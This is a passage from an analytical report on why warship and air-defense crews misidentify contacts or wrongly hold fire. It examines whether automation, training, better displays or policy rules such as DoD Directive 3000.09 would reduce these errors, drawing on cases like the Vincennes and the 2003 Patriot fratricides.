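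Another possibility is that crews fail most often just after the level of threat changes. Montgomery comes close to this view when she writes that peacetime training teaches people to trust human judgment over machines, while survival in war requires trusting the machine. A crew that moves suddenly from peace to war may bring the wrong habits with it. It may also be too slow to revise its estimate of how likely an attack is, as on the Stark, or revise it too far, as perhaps happened with Flight 752.

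Many of the cases happened soon after fighting began. The F-15Es were shot down on the third day of a war, a day after the deaths at Port Shuaiba. The Tornado was shot down in the first days of the 2003 invasion, and the Gettysburg fired on the night of its strike group's first attack on the Houthis. But the second fatal Patriot accident came almost two weeks into the invasion, and Russian air defenses hit the Azerbaijani airliner nearly three years into the war in Ukraine.

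Wars also tend to open with intense air activity, so a constant error rate would still produce more accidents in the first few days. Because crews can react too little or too much to a change, almost any error near a change can seem to support the hypothesis. A fair test would fix the period in advance, such as the first 72 hours after a change in alert level, and compare errors per decision inside and outside that period.

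### Data that could settle it

The three explanations predict different patterns. The table shows wrong engagements as a share of decisions about harmless contacts, and wrong restraint as a share of decisions about hostile ones.

| Explanation | Wrong engagements in the gray zone, compared with war | Wrong restraint in the gray zone, compared with war | Soon after a sudden change in threat |
|---|---|---|---|
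| Ambiguity makes judgment worse | More common | More common | Little further change |
| Strict rules change the type of error | Less common | More common | Errors change only if the rules do |
| Sudden changes cause errors | Similar once the threat is steady | Similar once the threat is steady | At least one error becomes more common |

Even if gray-zone operations produced more of both errors, that would not prove Montgomery's claim unless the errors came from poor judgment rather than poor evidence. To find out, reviewers would have to see only what each crew could have known, without learning the outcome, and judge whether that information supported the crew's decision.

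Navies would therefore need to log every time a crew seriously considered firing, including when it held fire. The log should contain the sensor data, the orders in force, the alert level, the time available and the contact's identity if it was later established. Many contacts would remain unidentified, and leaving them out would remove the most ambiguous cases.

Real encounters may be too rare to settle the question soon. If 4% of gray-zone decisions and 2% of wartime decisions are wrong, researchers would need about 1,140 decisions from each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 50 gray-zone decisions a year, collecting enough from that setting would take almost 23 years.

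Simulators could produce the numbers faster. Researchers could show many crews identical contacts while randomly varying the rules and whether the preceding days had been calm, tense or suddenly changed. The main difficulty would be recreating boredom, because crews expect something to happen in an exercise. It would take many uneventful watches to make them expect an approaching aircraft to fly past, as the Stark's officers did.

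## Whether more automation, training or better displays would reduce the errors

It may take decades of real encounters to show whether gray-zone crews misjudge more often, but navies have to choose equipment and training in the meantime. Montgomery thinks they should rely more on machines, which she expects to help crews defend themselves and spare civilians, especially when time is short.

Montgomery blames human error partly on three mental shortcuts that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a familiar type (representativeness) or by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and they adjust too little from their first estimate (anchoring). She thinks the crew of the Vincennes took the airliner for a fighter partly because it had left an airfield that fighters also used, and because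 they remembered the recent attack on the Stark. She thinks Patriot operators in 2003 stayed anchored to the trust they had learned in training, even after the first friendly-fire accident.

Memories of the Stark can't distort a computer's output, but its programmers can write the same mental shortcuts into its rules. An order to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy applies the representativeness heuristic, and a machine would carry it out faster and more consistently than a crew would.

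Montgomery wants crews to base their trust in a machine on being able to predict what it will do and trace how it reached its output, and she wants clear accountability for mistakes. She would start by using AI for the steps before firing, such as finding and tracking targets, so that people have better reason to trust the system when they decide whether to fire.

Even simple software can fail to meet these conditions. Michael Lindemann, a naval engineer, wrote in 1987 that a commander had no simple way to understand the full set of if-then rules loaded into Aegis. Montgomery expects software that learns from data to be even harder to trace.

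Accountability has also been weak. The captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his service, and the Army cleared the lieutenant in charge of a Patriot battery in one of the 2003 accidents. Montgomery worries that people who expect no consequences have less reason to reduce the risks of automation. But punishing crews for firing wrongly could make later crews wait too long to fire.

### Obeying or overruling the machine

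Montgomery argues that the airliner's passengers might have survived if the Vincennes' crew had relied on Aegis. In the Patriot accidents, however, people died because crews relied on the machine. The table shows the actual or probable results of acting on the machine's output and of ignoring it.

| Machine's output | Acting on it | Ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis's record of the airliner climbing | Might have prevented the launch | The crew overlooked it and fired |
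| Military code on the Vincennes' IFF set | The crew believed it and fired | Would have removed one reason to fire |
| Patriot's missile warning about the British Tornado | The crew fired, killing two airmen | Would probably have saved the aircraft |
| Patriot's warnings of nine Iraqi ballistic missiles | Crews fired, and the missiles did no damage | Might have let missiles hit troops |

Fogarty, who led the Vincennes investigation, was cautious about whether more automation would reduce errors. In a passage that Montgomery quotes, he wrote that the captain "might not have engaged" if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. But the false military code also came from a machine, so a crew told to trust the equipment would still not have known which reading to believe.

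Relying on Aegis's data is also different from letting Aegis fire on its own. Suppose the crew had loaded a rule to shoot any assumed enemy that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles. The airliner met those conditions, so Aegis would have fired on it earlier than Captain Rogers did. Requiring that the aircraft also be descending would have spared the airliner, but Aegis would then not have fired on an attacker that launched its missiles from level flight.

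Patriot crews would have done badly by ignoring the system altogether. American batteries fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. If every interception prevented the same harm, obeying every warning was better than ignoring every warning unless shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. Crews could have done better than either policy by treating doubtful warnings differently from clear ones, but they needed a way to distinguish them. Montgomery quotes an embedded reporter who described operators wondering whether a target was real or a false detection by the computer.

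Kahn and colleagues explain that the computers on Airbus airliners stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, whereas Boeing's warn pilots but let them go ahead. Both manufacturers have good safety records. The 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, followed a software change that Boeing had not explained properly to pilots. This suggests that knowing what the machine will do matters more than whether the person or the machine has the final say. But a warship's crew has much less experience to learn from than airlines, which have millions of ordinary flights.

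### Which ambiguity a machine can reduce

Automation can help more with identifying a contact than with establishing its intent or which rules apply. Software can compare a track with flight plans and airline schedules in moments, a check that the Vincennes' identification supervisor had to make by hand. A program might learn to recognize aircraft that behave like past attackers, but there are few examples to learn from, and an opponent who knows the pattern can avoid it. Each added classifier also gives the crew another output to interpret.

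Automation could still prevent many errors. If misidentification caused half of a crew's errors and misread intent caused the rest, a machine that prevented 80% of the misidentifications would reduce total errors by 40%. Five in six of the remaining errors would be about intent.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that software cannot encode everything a good decision requires. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants who are lawful targets, yet miss a fact that makes attacking them wrong. They would therefore train people's character, practical judgment and intuition. They also describe judgment as a finite resource, which is a reason not to use up an operator's attention on hundreds of routine alerts.

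The argument is philosophical and doesn't show that such training reduces errors. It is most convincing when people have time to notice what the software has missed. It fits the Vincennes case poorly, because the crew's intuition that the aircraft was attacking was wrong even though the console showed the correct altitude.

### When people can't keep up

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues against relying on people to supervise autonomous weapons. The group accepts that automation is valuable when there is too much data, too little time or no working radio link. But people are least able to catch the machine's mistakes under those conditions.

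ARI also cautions that classifiers can fail without warning outside the conditions they were trained on. Developers first trained the image software in the Pentagon's Maven system on images of Afghanistan and the Middle East. The software was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, so the developers needed new satellite images from Ukraine.

An opponent can cause such failures deliberately. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made image software read it as a speed limit sign. ARI wants people in the loop partly because they can recognize such tricks. A person looking at the sign would recognize this one, but an operator who sees only the software's label on a console would have no way to detect it.

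ARI asks Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could get waivers, and the rule would exclude defensive systems that must respond faster. ARI bases the figure on research suggesting that people understand very little of a situation in under about three seconds and gain little more after seven. Some of that research concerns drivers taking over from automated cars, who can look at the road, while an air-defense operator may have to ask another unit what is in the sky.

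The proposed five-second minimum would have made little difference to the Tornado. It would probably not apply to defenses like Patriot, and the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. ARI puts the time at less than ten seconds. On either account, the crew had about five seconds or more but lacked independent information about the aircraft.

Without the exclusion, the rule could make wrong restraint much more common. In Montgomery's fictional scene, a Mach 3 missile would reach the ship in 22 seconds, so a five-second wait would use almost a quarter of that time.

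ARI's other main proposal, which would help crews more directly, is to make developers document an AI system's training data, tests, appropriate uses and known failures before the Pentagon buys it. Montgomery's remedy also requires this documentation, since operators can't predict failures that nobody has told them about, such as Patriot's misclassification of aircraft.

### The Navy's program after the Vincennes

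The Stark and Vincennes incidents led the Office of Naval Research to sponsor the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program, according to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris. Researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated an Aegis cruiser's combat center and used it to study displays and training.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first tested experienced officers in demanding peacekeeping scenarios near a coast. Using existing displays, the officers mixed up track numbers and sometimes misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a contact despite new information. The Vincennes' crew made similar mistakes in combat, but the officers in the laboratory were in no danger, so poor displays and the limits of memory can evidently cause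 such errors without mortal fear.

The researchers then designed a decision aid based on how officers think when they must decide quickly in ambiguous situations (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996, *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*). It displayed a contact's altitude and range over time, so officers didn't have to remember earlier readings. It also listed the evidence for and against treating the contact as a threat, along with the assumptions involved, but left the decision to the officers.

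Eight experienced officers used the aid alongside an ordinary tactical display, and the researchers compared their performance with performance in similar scenarios without the aid. Officers using the aid needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

This is encouraging evidence that better displays can make officers less likely to hold back wrongly. The effect on wrong engagements is less certain, because a greater willingness to act could by itself explain the additional defensive actions. The early identifications suggest that the officers' understanding improved too, but eight officers are far too few to show whether the aid would prevent a rare error such as firing on an airliner.

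Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five people. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1999) taught teams to recognize rising stress and adapt how they worked together, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams improved and did better than a control group.

Marvin Cohen and his colleagues taught naval officers to question their own assessments. An officer would explain what a contact was doing, then imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown the explanation to be wrong and look for another. Officers with this training noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations. The exercise addresses scenario fulfillment directly, but an officer who can always find another explanation might never fire. Cohen's method therefore includes a quick check of whether there is time to keep thinking.

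Another part of the program taught teams to review their exercises for moments when someone should have corrected a colleague's mistake or taken over some work. The Navy had studied how to teach this kind of backup decades earlier, but Navy investigators found that it was missing when the Gettysburg fired on American jets.

The program's experiments could establish less about stress than its name implies. In one of the team experiments, training clearly affected performance, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. If a scenario doesn't put people under enough pressure to affect them, it can't show whether the training would still work when they feared for their lives.

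The Navy also wanted training that crews could do at sea, because budgets and crews were shrinking and ships were spending more time overseas. McCarthy and colleagues describe an interactive trainer, based on the program's findings, that sailors could use at their own pace. A sailor using it alone could learn what a cue means or what to do next, but would get little practice telling a superior that he is wrong.

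### Making crews less dependent on one answer

People use an aid better when they know how reliable it is, as Wang and colleagues found with combat identification. An aid can also show how its confidence changes from case to case. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 pilots fly a simulator with an aid that advised them on handling icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change. Those who saw the changes stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

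A warship display that showed the software's confidence would probably reduce wrong engagements when confidence was low. However, confidence might also be low for a new type of missile that was missing from the training data. A crew that always held fire at low confidence would therefore be most vulnerable to unfamiliar weapons.

Operators could preserve an independent opinion by recording their own judgment before seeing the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice about food. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, though participants disliked the methods. But participants in the robot experiments by Holbrook and colleagues always answered first, and they still reversed more than half of their answers when the robot disagreed.

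A recorded answer would still let a supervisor see that the operator and the machine disagreed. But recording it takes time, and operators who have already answered "harmless" may be slower to accept a correct warning.

Training that includes failures of the automation can make people check it more. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 participants used an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis. But operators who see too many staged failures might reject correct warnings, as the students Dzindolet studied did after watching an aid make mistakes. Exercises therefore also need cases in which the machine is right and the operator's first impression is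 wrong.

The ICRC recommends that people be able to compare software's output with another source of information. The benefit can be very large if the sources are independent. For example, the invented classifier flags 99% of hostile contacts and 2% of harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 contacts is hostile, a flagged contact has a 4.7% chance of being hostile. If an equally good, independent source also flags it, the chance rises to 71%.

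Requiring both sources to agree that a contact is hostile raises the share of attackers that the crew misses from about 1% to 2%. If the second source works only 80% of the time and the crew rules out an attack whenever it is unavailable, the share rises to about 22%. A crew can avoid most of that increase by treating an unavailable source as no evidence either way. The Gettysburg's crew, whose IFF system was faulty, made the mistake of treating a missing reply as evidence of a threat.

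Sometimes a crew can get more time. The ICRC notes that armed forces have used "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down, to reduce civilian casualties. If the patrol ship facing a drone 9 kilometers away turned and sailed directly away from it at 15 meters per second, the drone would take ten minutes to arrive instead of five. The same turn would gain about a third of a second against a Mach 3 missile 12 nautical miles away.

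Warnings and maneuvers also provide evidence of intent, since a drone that follows a ship through a turn is probably not there by accident. A crew should combine these steps with preparations to defend itself, as the crew of the destroyer Coontz did. In the gray zone, however, turning away can give the opponent what it wanted. A ship that leaves disputed waters whenever a drone approaches avoids both kinds of error but fails in its mission.

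Extra time did not prevent the mistaken strike in Kabul, so crews also need to use such time to look for evidence that could change their minds.

### What governments require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its January 2023 edition, which ARI treated as current in April 2026, still calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, so the phrase does not require a human in the loop to approve every shot.

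The US directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most new systems before the military develops and fields them. It exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as Aegis and Patriot do in their automatic modes. The exemption is understandable, since wrongly holding fire in such an attack could be fatal, but it covers the kind of system involved in the best-documented accidents.

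In January 2026 the Pentagon published a new AI strategy, and Secretary Pete Hegseth called for adopting AI at "wartime speed". Faster adoption does not change what the directive requires, but it could leave testers less time to find the conditions in which a system fails, and crews less time to learn them.

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train personnel to understand the capabilities and limitations of military AI, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This resembles Montgomery's condition that people understand the machine before they trust it.

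A group of government experts at the United Nations has been negotiating over autonomous weapons. In 2018 the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked an attempt to start work on a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, according to Montgomery. The group's provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

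Neither passage mentions algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues consider potentially just as harmful. They cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may help explain why mistaken inaction gets less attention. A navy that followed the UN wording by teaching crews to doubt their machines could make them more likely to ignore a correct missile warning.
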